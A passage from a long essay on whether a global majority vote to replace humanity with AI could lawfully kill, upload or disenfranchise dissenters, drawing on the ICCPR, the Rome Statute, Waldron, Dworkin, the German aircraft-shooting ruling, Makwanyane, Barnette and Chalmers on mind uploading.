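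A state also could not escape the ban on arbitrary killing by making a reservation, which is a statement, made on joining a treaty, that excludes or modifies one of its provisions. The Committee holds that no state may make a reservation to this ban, because it would defeat the purpose of the Covenant. It is also too late for states that have already joined to make one.

A right can be non-derogable without being absolute. In paragraph 10, the Committee accepts that some killings are not arbitrary, such as those that result from lethal force in self-defence. It also accepts that killing that complies with the laws of war is generally not arbitrary, and that countries that have kept the death penalty may use it within strict limits. An emergency cannot suspend the right, but it may affect whether a particular killing counts as arbitrary.

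Supporters of replacement could therefore say that the right already has exceptions and that voters should be free to add another. War is their best example, because it is the only one of these exceptions to permit the deaths of people who have done nothing. A commander may lawfully attack a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, as long as the expected deaths are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. But the commander may not target the civilians themselves, and a plan to kill dissenters would target them. A pro-replacement country also could not create the exception by invading a country that voted no, because the Committee holds that a state whose aggression causes deaths violates Article 6.

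### How a treaty can bind later majorities

In paragraph 34, the Committee says that states that have abolished the death penalty may not bring it back, even if voters change their minds. Many of these states have also joined the Covenant's Second Optional Protocol, a separate treaty that commits them to abolition and has no exit clause. The Committee considers abolition legally irrevocable.

Kyrgyzstan abolished the death penalty in 2007 and ratified the protocol in 2010, according to ConstitutionNet's *Reinstating the death penalty in the Constitution*. After someone raped and murdered a girl in September 2025, the authorities proposed restoring execution for raping a child and for murders involving rape. JURIST's *UN condemns death penalty revival in Kyrgyzstan as violation of international law* (2025) reports that they planned to withdraw from the protocol and hold a referendum on the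 change.

The referendum never took place. President Sadyr Zhaparov asked the Constitutional Court for its opinion, and on 10 December 2025 the judges answered that the amendment could not be put to the voters. Kabar's *Constitutional Court rules out reinstatement of death penalty in Kyrgyzstan* (2025) reports that they relied on the country's constitution, which treats human rights as the highest value, and on the protocol, which Kyrgyzstan had joined with no end date. The amendment would have restored execution for people who rape and murder children. Since Kyrgyz voters may not approve that, they can hardly approve executing people who have only voted against replacing humanity with AI.

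The case is good evidence that a treaty can stop a referendum, but only where judges are willing to enforce it. Judges in a country with a different constitution might have let the vote go ahead.

The Covenant has no withdrawal clause either. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1997, the UN replied that it could not leave unless every other party agreed. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* still lists North Korea as a party.

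All the states together could amend the Covenant, but an amendment that took away the right to life might be invalid, because the Committee describes the obligations in Article 6 as peremptory. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and only a new norm of the same rank, accepted by the international community of states as a whole, can change such a norm. The legal right to life therefore ultimately depends on what states accept, unlike Locke's natural right, but a referendum cannot change it.

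### May a people choose its own end?

Supporters of the killing plan can also cite Article 1(1) of the Covenant, which gives all peoples the right of self-determination, by which they freely determine their political status and pursue their development. If a people may decide to become independent or to join another country, perhaps it may also decide to come to an end.

Article 5(1) stops a majority from using the right of self-determination to justify violating the right to life, though it doesn't create a new ban on killing. Under Article 5(1), nothing in the Covenant gives a state, group or person a right to do anything aimed at destroying the rights the Covenant recognises, or at limiting them more than it allows. A people is a group, and a plan to kill its members is aimed at destroying their right to life.

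The argument from self-determination has other weaknesses. Article 1 gives the right to "peoples", and humanity as a whole does not seem to be one. If it were, the Navajo or the Danes would presumably lose their own right whenever the rest of the world outvoted them. And if each people decides for itself, a people that votes against replacement has the same right as one that votes for it.

Self-determination is a stronger defence for plans that kill nobody. A people could freely choose a peaceful union with its neighbours, knowing that its separate identity would fade within a few generations. If its members all chose to have no children, they would not destroy anyone's right to life. A plan to hand government over to AI permanently is more doubtful, because it might well destroy citizens' right under Article 25 of the Covenant to take part in public affairs and to vote in genuine periodic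 elections. But dissenters would be relying on Article 25, which a state can suspend in an emergency, not Article 6.

### Extermination and genocide

Article 6 makes the state responsible, but the officials who carried out the killings could also go to prison. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, murder and extermination are crimes against humanity when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population and the accused knows about the attack. The Statute defines an attack as a course of conduct that follows the policy of a state or organisation. A law passed by referendum that ordered the killings would be strong evidence of such a policy.

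Extermination includes deliberately imposing conditions of life, such as depriving people of food and medicine, to bring about "the destruction of part of a population". A defence lawyer would have a weak argument that the killing plan falls outside this definition because it destroys the whole population. The definition only gives what extermination "includes", and anyone who destroys a whole population destroys every part of it. If the officials singled out dissenters, prosecutors could add a charge of persecution on political grounds.

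Officials could not cite the law or the 70% as a defence. Obeying a government order is sometimes a defence under the Statute, but never for genocide or crimes against humanity, because orders to commit them are always manifestly unlawful. The Statute also covers attempts, so prosecutors could act before the plan succeeded.

The legal definition of genocide fits the killing of all humans awkwardly, though most people would probably call it genocide. The definition requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Anyone who means to kill all humans arguably also means to destroy every nation and religion, but not "as such", because officials who carried out the plan would kill a Peruvian Catholic for being human, not for being Peruvian or Catholic. Dissenters do not qualify as a group either, since the definition leaves out political groups. The charge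 would be much stronger if one nation had voted no and the others had set out to destroy it.

The drafters of the 1948 definition of genocide had in mind attempts to wipe out particular peoples. The largest possible massacre would fall outside it, which may seem absurd, but this would make little difference in practice. The crime of extermination covers the same killings, and the court can impose life imprisonment for either crime.

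The court's jurisdiction is a bigger problem. The court can normally act only if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. Otherwise the UN Security Council has to refer the case. The United States, China and Russia are not members, and each can veto a referral.

### What the law makes of consent

The Human Rights Committee is more cautious than Feinberg about letting dying patients consent to their own deaths. In paragraph 9 of its General Comment, it tells states to take adequate measures to prevent suicide, but it neither requires nor forbids them to allow assisted dying. States that allow doctors to help adults who are in severe pain and want to die with dignity must have strong safeguards to verify that each patient has made a "free, informed, explicit and unambiguous decision".

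A referendum could not meet this standard on anyone's behalf, because the decision has to be the patient's own. The paragraph also does not clearly cover healthy volunteers who want to make way for an AI or be destructively uploaded, since the Committee wrote it about suffering patients. A state that organised the deaths of healthy volunteers would find it hard to show that it was also trying to prevent suicide.

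Volunteers would have little more success claiming that a right to life includes a right to give life up. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002), Diane Pretty, who was dying of a degenerative disease, wanted an assurance that prosecutors would not charge her husband if he assisted her suicide, a crime punishable by up to fourteen years in prison. She relied on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life much as Article 6 of the ICCPR does. She argued that the article protects people from others and not from themselves, so it leaves them free to choose whether to go on living.

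Her argument had some support in the court's earlier decisions, where the judges had held that the freedom to join an association includes a freedom not to join one. They decided that the right to life does not work in the same way. They reasoned that a freedom implies a choice about whether to use it, but Article 2 is worded differently and is not concerned with what people choose to do with their lives. They concluded that Article 2 gives no right to die, whether at the hands of another person or with the help of a public authority.

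The judges did not decide whether countries that allow assisted suicide violate the right to life. In 2011, in *Haas v. Switzerland*, the same court accepted that people who can decide freely have some right to choose how and when their lives end. It based this right on respect for private life and did not require the state to supply the means. English law already let adults of sound mind refuse treatment that would keep them alive, even for unreasonable reasons.

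So the law leaves supporters less free than Vallentyne would, because most states may prevent a killing the victim has consented to, and many do. The difference hardly matters for dissenters, because they have not consented.

### Gaps in the protection

Only states can violate the Covenant, so an AI company that set out to kill everyone would be committing murder under national law but would not itself be violating Article 6. The Committee tries to close this gap by requiring governments to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from companies. In a submission to the Committee, the International Commission of Jurists (2015) quoted its earlier view that a state has not fully met its obligations unless it protects people from private actors as well as from its own agents. This duty is less useful to a dissenter if the company is more powerful than the government or has the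 government's support.

Some states have not joined the treaty. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Oman joined in November 2025, but China, which signed in 1998, has never ratified. Cuba, Comoros, Nauru, Palau and Saint Lucia have also signed without ratifying. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Singapore and Myanmar have done neither. China's absence matters most here because several leading AI developers are Chinese. As a signatory, China must not defeat the treaty's purpose, and killing everybody would presumably do that. Many international lawyers also think that the ban on arbitrary killing has become customary law, which binds even states that have not joined a treaty.

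Enforcement is weak even against states that have joined the Covenant. The Committee has no police and cannot fine a government or arrest a minister. Individuals can complain only about states that have accepted the complaints protocol, which the United States has not. When someone on death row complains, the Committee can ask the government to delay the execution, and it considers a refusal incompatible with the state's obligations. Belarus has nevertheless executed prisoners whose complaints were still pending. A government determined to kill its whole population would be unlikely to stop because the Committee asked it to. The dissenters' best hope would be judges, police officers and soldiers in their own country who refused to carry out an unlawful order.

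The worldwide referendum would have no legal status, because states make international law and no treaty provides for a vote by all the world's adults. A 70% majority's decision would become law only where governments enacted it, and in each of the 175 member states that law would violate Article 6. Merging the states into a world government first would probably not free the majority from the treaty. In a 1997 General Comment, issued after North Korea tried to withdraw, the Committee took the view that the Covenant's rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them when one state takes over from another.

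## Why should the majority not decide what the right to life covers?

A supporter of replacement could accept that everyone has a right to life and still insist that the people should set its limits by majority vote. Locke denied legislatures any arbitrary power over life, and the Human Rights Committee holds that a killing can be arbitrary even when national law permits it. But people disagree about what "arbitrary" means, so somebody has to decide what the right covers, and no voter chose Locke or the Committee's experts to do it.

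### The case for voting on rights

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron develops this objection in detail in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He argues that courts should not have the power to override an elected legislature's laws on the ground that they violate rights. Waldron believes in rights himself and does not discuss anything like a killing plan, so supporters of such a plan would be using his argument for a purpose he did not address.

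The argument begins with the fact that people who take rights seriously still disagree about abortion, racist speech and the treatment of criminal suspects, often about the central uses of a right as well as the marginal ones. Most of them argue in good faith. Society still needs a decision, so it needs a procedure for making one. A citizen who dislikes the result can fairly ask why those people made the decision and why they used that method.

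If a citizen disagrees with a decision about rights and asks why they should accept it, there is a decent answer when a legislature made the decision. The members were chosen in elections that gave every voter an equal say. They then decided by majority vote, which favours no outcome in advance and gives each opinion as much weight as it can have if all are to count equally. The answer is much weaker when a court made the decision, because judges do not represent anybody. Judges also decide by majority vote. On the US Supreme Court, five votes beat four, however good the arguments of the four are. Moving a question about rights from the legislature to that court therefore still leaves it to a majority vote, but with only nine voters.

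Waldron also doubts that judges give better answers. They spend much of their time on precedents and the wording of a bill of rights, while legislators can discuss the moral question itself. In the 1960s, the British Parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished the death penalty for murder, all by ordinary legislation.

Waldron thinks it is confused to reply, as people often do, that minorities need protection from the tyranny of the majority. Anyone who loses a dispute about rights can call the result tyrannical, but losing a vote is not in itself an injury, and the losers may be mistaken about what rights they have. He also rejects the objection that a majority should not judge its own case, because some person or institution must make the final decision, and whoever makes it will be judging whether their own view is acceptable.

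Supporters of replacement could adapt all of this to the 70/30 vote. Every adult could vote, and the dissenters' votes counted as much as anyone's. If nine judges then rule that the right to life forbids the plan, their opinion overrides that of several billion people who may have thought about that right just as hard.

Hutchinson (2009) takes a more strongly democratic position than Waldron and doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for reaching correct decisions about rights. If Hutchinson is right, it makes little sense to prefer judges for their accuracy. But the majority would also lack reliable grounds for deciding whether it may kill people, which is a good reason not to kill them.

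### Waldron's conditions

Waldron says that his argument holds only for a society that meets four conditions:

- It has democratic institutions in reasonably good order, including universal adult suffrage and a legislature that deliberates carefully.
- It has independent courts, also in reasonably good order, whose judges are mostly unelected.
- Most of its members are committed to individual and minority rights.
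- They nevertheless disagree, substantially and in good faith, about what those rights are.

The worldwide referendum has trouble meeting Waldron's requirement of good democratic institutions. He defends legislatures that hold hearings, send bills to committees and debate them several times, usually in two chambers. Humanity has no such legislature, and a single yes-or-no ballot has none of these safeguards. His argument would apply better to a national parliament that debated replacement for years.

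The commitment to rights is a bigger difficulty. Waldron says that people committed to rights accept that individuals have interests and liberties that others should not deny them merely because most people would find it convenient. A majority that votes to kill innocent people for being in the way hardly seems committed to rights in this sense. Its members may object that this begs the question, since Waldron warns against assuming that people who disagree about a right do not take it seriously. The warning is fair, but they should then be able to say what the dissenters' right to life still protects, because very little of it remains if it doesn't protect an innocent person from deliberate killing.

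Compulsory uploading is different because a voter who sincerely believes that the uploaded copy is the same person may care a great deal about the right to life and think the plan respects it. So Waldron's argument is more useful to a majority that wants to settle a real dispute about what counts as taking a life than to one that wants permission to take lives.

Waldron also distinguishes a decisional minority, the people who voted on the losing side, from a topical minority, the people whose rights the decision concerns. The two are often different. Many men support abortion rights, for example, and many women oppose them. Waldron thinks majority tyranny is a serious worry when the two groups coincide, as they did when white legislators outvoted black legislators to preserve white privilege. The groups would be identical under a law to kill everyone who voted no. A law to kill everyone would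 not single out a minority, because its supporters would die too, but only the supporters would be getting what they voted for.

In a more important concession, made in a footnote, Waldron credits Dworkin with convincing him that people in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on who goes overboard. They may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or asking the oldest to leave. A law that condemns the losers of the referendum picks out who dies, even if it does so by category. Supporters could call a law that condemns everyone a general rule. But a lifeboat rule exists to save the other passengers when somebody has to go, and this law would condemn everyone when nobody had to die.

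Even if all four conditions held, the argument would only show who should have the final say. Waldron thinks there may be true answers about rights, and he accepts that democratic majorities sometimes get them wrong and act tyrannically. So a majority could have the authority to decide and still wrong the dissenters with its decision.

### Dworkin's trumps

Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013), an American legal philosopher, compared rights to trumps in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), because even a low trump beats a high card of another suit. A benefit to the community is normally a good enough reason for a law. Saying that someone has a right not to be treated in a certain way means that such a benefit is not a good enough reason to treat them that way.

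Dworkin argues that we need rights partly to correct for counting people's preferences about how others live. Suppose 70 people want to become software and also want the other 30 to stop living as humans. The first wish is about their own lives. The second is about other people's lives, and Dworkin calls it an external preference. The 30 want only to keep their own lives. If the tally includes the second wish, the 70 get a say over the lives of the 30 as well as their own, so Dworkin thinks this count only looks equal.

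The argument is effective against a majority that defends a killing plan on the grounds that many people want it. It is less effective against voters who say they are expressing a considered judgement that AI should replace humanity, rather than a wish. It also doesn't settle who decides which rights people hold, a question Waldron could still raise while agreeing that rights are trumps. And Dworkin accepted that a government may override a right to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe, so a dissenter's right might not always prevail.

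Dworkin gives a further reply in *Freedom's Law* (1996), which Waldron discusses at length. He argues that a majority's decision has no authority over a person unless the other voters already regard that person with equal concern and respect. If a gang of terrorists votes on whether to kill a hostage, the vote has no authority, even if the hostage gets a ballot. This comparison is awkward for supporters of the killing plan, who relied on the ballot to justify it.

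Waldron answers that Dworkin's condition can be read in two ways. If it requires voters to hold the correct view of one another's rights, no real society meets it. If it only requires them to take one another's rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are, a society can meet it and still disagree. This answer is good for abortion or campaign spending but weaker for the killing plan, because the plan's supporters would have to show that they had seriously tried to work out the rights of the people they then voted to kill. Dworkin's reply is about when a majority has authority, though, and he said that it doesn't by itself give judges the final say. Judges can also be wrong about what democracy requires.

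### Equality as a limit on democracy

The American political scientist Robert Dahl trusted courts much less than Dworkin did, but he too thought that democracy limits what a majority may do. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he bases democracy on the idea that each person's interests deserve equal consideration. On this view, the democratic process consists partly of rights, such as the right to vote, to speak and to organise. If a majority takes these rights away from a minority, it is no longer following the process that gives its decisions their authority, so it cannot claim that democracy entitled it to take them away.

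Killing people takes away all their political rights, so Dahl's argument rules out a law to kill only the dissenters. But the argument protects life because citizens must be alive to take part in politics. That seems a rather indirect account of what is wrong with killing them, and it hardly covers infants or adults who can no longer vote. Dahl's argument also applies to a plan that kills nobody, because a permanent handover of government to AI would take away everyone's political rights.

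Thomas Christiano, an American philosopher, also starts from equality. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Everyone is fallible and tends to confuse their own interests with the common good, so an equal vote is the way to show that no one's judgement automatically counts for more. But a majority that votes to take away some people's political rights or basic liberties, or to leave them destitute, openly treats them as inferiors. It has no authority to do this, because its authority comes from the equality it is denying.

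Christiano's argument is a more direct objection to killing dissenters than Dahl's is, because the majority would be treating the dissenters' interest in staying alive as worth nothing. Supporters could try to avoid this objection by making the law apply to everyone, but that would be equal treatment only in the sense that everyone would die. Dissenters would be killed for a future they rejected, when only the supporters had agreed to die for it.

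However, Christiano leaves the decision to the vote when the inequality is open to reasonable dispute. He might therefore let a majority decide how much risk a society should accept from a new technology, if the risk fell on everyone alike. His argument helps dissenters most when the wrong is obvious, and supporters of uploading would deny that the wrong is obvious.

### Losers who cannot try again

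People who lose an election can usually accept the result because they may win the next one. In its 2009 judgment on the EU's Treaty of Lisbon, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated an active opposition with a chance to become the majority as a feature of every representative democracy. If the 70% kill the 30%, the opposition has no such chance, and the majority has killed the people most likely to reverse its decision.

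This reply does not depend on any theory of natural rights, and it should trouble a committed majoritarian. The 70% get their authority from winning a vote, but if they changed their minds a year later, nobody could bring the dead back to vote again, and the children would never get to vote at all.

The loss of a second chance is an additional wrong in killing dissenters, but probably not the main one. Majorities often make irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley or going to war, and few people think that democracies may never do so. A permanent minority of 1% may have no realistic hope of winning a later vote anyway, yet killing its members would be just as wrong. An argument based on that loss also applies to a handover that voters could not undo, even if the AI kept everybody alive and healthy.

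The irreversibility of replacement is a reason to let courts veto it, as well as to require a larger majority or a longer delay. In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, the American constitutional lawyer Richard Fallon (2008) proposes that courts and legislatures should both have a veto over laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. He does not claim that courts are more likely than legislatures to define rights correctly. The rules of criminal trials similarly make it harder to convict than to acquit, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If a court wrongly blocked replacement, supporters could try again later, but nobody could reverse a replacement that a court had wrongly allowed.

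### The German aircraft case

All these replies leave open whether a state may kill some innocent people to save others. Germany's parliament tried to authorise this after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed safely. The Aviation Security Act, which took effect in January 2005, allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft, even one full of passengers, if someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it.

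Six people who often flew challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared it void because the federal government had no power to use military weapons inside the country in this way, and because killing the passengers and crew would violate their right to life together with their human dignity.

The judges had to rely on dignity because Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows parliament to limit the right to life by statute but allows no limits on dignity. The guarantee of dignity forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. The judges reasoned that passengers on a hijacked plane are already helpless against the hijackers. If the state shoots the plane down, it too treats the passengers as objects, because it decides on its own whether they live and kills them as a means of saving others.

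The judges then considered five arguments for the law. Supporters of replacement could use a version of each.

**Presumed consent.** Some people argued that anyone who boards a plane accepts the possibility of being shot down if hijackers seize it. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". Supporters of replacement might likewise say that people who take part in a referendum agree to accept the result. But if boarding a plane is not consent to being killed, voting against replacement cannot be either, because the dissenter has explicitly refused while the passenger has expressed no view.

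The judges said that a person's life and dignity have the same protection however long he or she has left, so the state could not justify shooting the passengers down by saying they would probably die within minutes anyway. They added that officials can rarely be sure that nobody will survive. On 11 September, passengers may have forced one of the hijacked planes off its course. People who think AI succession is inevitable could make a similar argument about dissenters, since they expect humans to lose out to AI sooner or later. That argument is even weaker, because the prediction is far less certain than an imminent plane crash and the dissenters would lose decades, not minutes.

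A third argument was that when hijackers turn a plane into a weapon, the people aboard become part of that weapon and must accept being treated as such. The judges thought this blatantly denied that the victims were human beings. Faggella's image of humanity carrying the flame of consciousness could lead to a similar mistake if anyone used it to justify killing. A torch is no longer needed once it has lit the next one, but people are more than carriers of something that others value.

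**Sacrifice for the community.** Some lawyers believe that citizens must give up their lives if nothing else can save the community from destruction. The judges did not decide whether such a duty exists, because the Aviation Security Act dealt with accidents and crimes, some of them politically motivated, that did not threaten to abolish the state. A supporter of replacement would have an odder case to make, since the dissenters would die for a community that the plan itself would end.

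**The duty to save others.** The state must also protect the people on the ground, and the government's supporters said that only shooting down the plane would do so. The judges replied that the state has wide freedom in choosing how to protect people but may use only means that the constitution allows. The passengers are also entitled to its protection. A government therefore could not defend the killing plan by promising that the successors would cure diseases or prevent wars, even if the promise were true and humans would benefit.

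### What the ruling permits and leaves open

The judges did not object on grounds of life or dignity to shooting down a plane that carried only attackers. The attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it at any time by giving up their plan, so holding them to the consequences of their choices respects them as people who can choose. The judges struck down this part of the law too, but only because the federal government lacked the power to pass it.

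This permission does not apply to dissenters, since voting no endangers nobody. It might apply to officials who set out to carry out a plan to kill people, since they would be creating the danger and could remove it by stopping. Loyal police would then seem to be allowed to use force against them if nothing milder worked.

The ruling's most serious gap is that it leaves the question about sacrifice open. Suppose a hostile state were about to destroy Germany's constitutional order, and the government believed that the order could survive only if it built an AI that would kill a third of its own citizens. The ruling would not settle whether those citizens had a duty to die, so it does not rule out every exception. But the government would struggle to show that the AI would save the constitutional order rather than replace it, and the passage about treating people as objects would count against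 the plan.

### Criticism of the ruling

In *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, the law professor Oliver Lepsius thinks the judges said more than they needed to, because the missing federal power was enough to void the law. Parliament could have supplied that power by amending the constitution, but it cannot amend the protection of dignity. By relying on dignity, the judges put the whole subject beyond parliament's reach, and Lepsius thinks they did so by giving in to public expectations.

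He also considers dignity a dangerous tool for judges. It is flexible enough to fit many cases, but once judges apply it, the result is all or nothing, and parliament can no longer regulate the matter. He thinks the Court had confused life with dignity since its 1975 abortion decision, and that it now shifted towards an older idea of dignity, concerned with how the law treats people, without openly saying so. He notes that the Court denied parliament the right to make "tragic choices" between a greater and a lesser evil. Yet he approves of much of the outcome and calls the Court the most reliable safeguard against the quiet loss of individual rights after 2001.

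A pilots' association told the judges that a fighter crew can learn very little about what is happening inside a suspicious plane, and Lepsius adds that it is almost impossible to see into the cockpit from outside. So an order to fire would usually be based on guesswork. That is a strong practical argument against the law, but a critic could ask what the judges would have said if the minister had been certain of what was happening on board.

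Another criticism is that the state would not be using the passengers as a means. The missile would save the people on the ground just as well if the plane had no passengers, and the minister would much prefer that. Their deaths are a terrible side effect of destroying the plane. Many philosophers think the difference between a means and a side effect matters, and some would allow the state to cause a few deaths as a side effect of saving thousands of people, especially if the few have only minutes to live.

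The criticism may be correct, but it wouldn't help the supporters of a killing plan, because such a plan aims at the dissenters' deaths. It could be more useful to a majority that built a risky AI, since that majority would be hoping that nobody died.

In 2012, the Court's two panels, sitting together, relaxed the ruling about federal power. They decided that the armed forces may use military weapons inside Germany in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions, but they did not withdraw the protection for innocent passengers under the ruling about dignity.

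### Clauses that no majority can amend

Germany's parliament can change most of the Basic Law by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Article 1, which protects human dignity, or Article 20, which makes the country a democracy governed by law. It also protects the country's federal structure.

Article 2, which contains the right to life, is not on this list, so Parliament could change its wording. But the Federal Constitutional Court holds that Parliament also cannot amend away the essential content of those basic rights that human dignity requires. A German majority that deleted the right to life to legalise a killing plan would still be bound by Article 1, and under the reasoning of the aircraft ruling the plan would violate it.

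In its 2009 judgment, the Court explained that this "eternity guarantee" was a response to Germany's experience of losing a free constitution, whether gradually or suddenly. It said that judges may not balance the principle of democracy against other interests, and that citizens must not be subject to an "inescapable political power" that they cannot freely determine. An AI government that voters could never remove would closely fit this description, so the clause may protect Germans against a handover plan even if nobody's life is in danger.

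Under Article 146, the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. If 70% of Germans adopted a new constitution that did not protect dignity, they would not be amending the old one, so Article 79(3) might not apply. The judges said that dignity, freedom and equality might bind even a people making a new constitution, because these values are universal, but they did not decide the question.

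A defender of the clause could answer, as Feinberg would, that dissenters keep a moral right to life regardless of the new constitution. But a court created by that constitution might have no legal grounds to enforce the right. The new state would still have Germany's treaty obligations, including Article 6 of the ICCPR.

Defenders of such clauses often compare them with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Waldron rejects the comparison for ordinary disputes about rights, because tying yourself down makes sense if you expect a fit of madness, but not if you might change your mind for good reasons. Supporters of replacement would say they have changed their minds after serious thought, and perhaps some have. But a clause that protects dignity leaves them free to give up their own lives and prevents a majority from taking the lives of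 others.

### South Africa and the death penalty

In *S v Makwanyane and Another* (1995), South Africa's Constitutional Court had to decide how much public opinion should count when a life was at stake. Two men sentenced to death for murder by a lower court had challenged the penalty under the country's first democratic constitution. The eleven judges abolished it for murder. According to the South African Institute of Race Relations' *Was abolishing the death penalty the right decision?* (2016), polls at the time showed that most South Africans supported the death penalty.

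According to the CSVR's *The Death Penalty and Public Opinion*, from a South African research centre on violence, the Court's president, Arthur Chaskalson, accepted that public opinion might have some relevance. But he held that it could not replace the judges' duty to uphold the constitution, because protecting rights would then depend on a public mandate, as it had when parliament was supreme. He rejected a referendum for the same reason. Courts were given the power to uphold the constitution to protect minorities and others who cannot protect themselves adequately through democratic politics.

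Dissenters would fit Chaskalson's description, since losing the vote would have shown them that democratic politics does not protect them. The argument also had force because of South Africa's history. Under apartheid, a parliament in which only white people could fully take part had been free to pass almost any law, so many South Africans had good reason to distrust parliamentary supremacy. Waldron's defence of legislatures would not have covered that parliament.

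Some South Africans wanted a referendum. The Mail & Guardian's editorial *Noose gets the gallows* (1995), from the week of the decision, replied that they had missed the point of having a bill of rights. Later opinion has been more mixed. *A New Role for a New Court* (2019), on the IACL-AIDC Blog, which is published by an association of constitutional lawyers, calls the judgment strikingly "court-centric" and raises a concern about relying too much on courts to achieve a constitution's goals.

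Britain reached much the same result through Parliament, which supports Waldron's claim that legislators can protect unpopular people. South Africa's protection is also less permanent than Germany's, because the 1996 constitution lets parliament amend the right to life if two-thirds of the lower house and six of the nine provinces agree. A 70% majority might well be able to amend it, though changing the founding values, which include human dignity, requires 75% of the lower house.

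### Schoolchildren and the American flag

The most quoted statement against voting on rights comes from a court case about schoolchildren. In 1942, West Virginia's board of education required pupils to salute the American flag. Jehovah's Witnesses consider this idolatry, and schools expelled their children for refusing. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the US Supreme Court ruled for the children by six votes to three.

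Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a bill of rights exists to put certain subjects beyond the reach of majorities and officials. He named life first among the rights that "may not be submitted to vote; they depend on the outcome of no elections". The case was about freedom of conscience, so it did not decide anything about killing. But the principle supports the dissenters. If a state may not force a child to salute a flag, it would need an extraordinary reason to force people to die for others' beliefs about the future.

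Waldron's followers can find support in the same case, because the children's right still depended on a vote, though one among nine judges rather than an election. Three years earlier, in a dispute from Pennsylvania, the Court had upheld a compulsory salute by eight votes to one. The constitution had not changed since then, but three judges had changed their minds and new judges had joined the Court. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who had written the earlier decision, dissented because he thought judges should not turn their own views of good policy into constitutional law.

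Jackson's statement also has a limit he did not mention, because enough elections in enough places could remove any right on his list from the US Constitution, including the right to life. Americans can amend the Constitution if two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states agree, and the text exempts almost nothing from amendment.

Courts would protect dissenters only if the judges were willing to. Waldron observes that people who defend courts as guardians of minorities assume that elites sympathize with the minority more than ordinary people do, and he doubts that this is always so. The current debate about AI succession gives some reason to share his doubt, since many known supporters of succession are founders, researchers and other influential people, while the general public seems to dislike even a handover. If judges came to share the founders' views, an elected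 parliament might protect dissenters better than a court would. In the hypothetical vote, 70% of the public already supports replacement, so the dissenters would have to hope that the judges still opposed it.

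## When does a plan take life without attacking anyone?

A judge who wanted to protect dissenters would easily recognise a plan to kill people. Compulsory uploading and withdrawal are harder to classify, because supporters of uploading would say that everyone survives it, while supporters of withdrawal would admit that some dissenters may die but deny that anyone had killed them.

### What happens to the dissenter's brain

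The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes several ways to copy a mind. Many people expect a destructive method to work first. Technicians would freeze the brain, cut it into layers, record the neurons in each layer and their connections, and load the record into a computer model that simulates how the neurons behaved. This would destroy the dissenter's brain and produce a program that talks and remembers like the dissenter.

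Gradual uploading would be gentler. Tiny machines would enter the living brain, and each would attach itself to a neuron, learn to imitate it, take over its function and move on to the next, until a computer was doing all the brain's work. Another option would be to scan the brain without destroying it, but Chalmers saw no near-term technology that could do this in enough detail.

Whether the dissenter survives depends on whether the program would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the dissenter or somebody new.

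Some philosophers think that only living tissue can be conscious. If they are right, the plan would replace every human being with a machine that feels nothing. Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not what it is made of. He imagines engineers replacing a person's neurons one by one with parts that respond in exactly the same way, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish when one tiny part was swapped or fade while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he concludes that the person very probably stays conscious throughout.

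This is a good argument if a computer can imitate a neuron perfectly, as Chalmers assumes. But that assumption also means nobody could check the result by asking, because a perfect imitation of the dissenter would report being conscious whether it was or not. Chalmers expects partial uploads to convince most people anyway, once their friends and relatives have had the procedure and seem fine. A 70% majority for uploading could easily form this way, and its confidence would rest on reports that uploads would give even if they weren't conscious.

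### Who wakes up?

A perfect copy of a person can still be a different person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If a murderer killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. So the dissenter's survival must depend on something more than similarity, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

On a bodily view, a person survives only as long as their living body or brain does, so destructive uploading kills the person and then makes a replica.

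On a psychological view, a person survives through the right kind of chain of memories, beliefs and intentions, so a conscious upload would probably be the same person as the dissenter. This view has trouble with uploading that leaves the original unharmed. Suppose technicians uploaded a man named Dave yesterday without damaging his body. Most people would say that the man who walked out of the clinic is Dave and that the program is a copy. But if the program is not Dave while his body lives, it is hard to see why destroying the body would turn it into him.

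Some philosophers answer that a person continues as whoever is most closely related to the earlier person. The man is the closest candidate while he lives, and the program takes his place if he does not. This view is consistent but gives strange results when the plan is compulsory. Suppose technicians copy a dissenter at noon without harming her, then destroy her body at one o'clock over her objections. They have surely killed her. If they destroy her body at noon instead, the theory implies that she survives as the copy. An hour's delay seems too small a difference to determine whether the technicians killed her.

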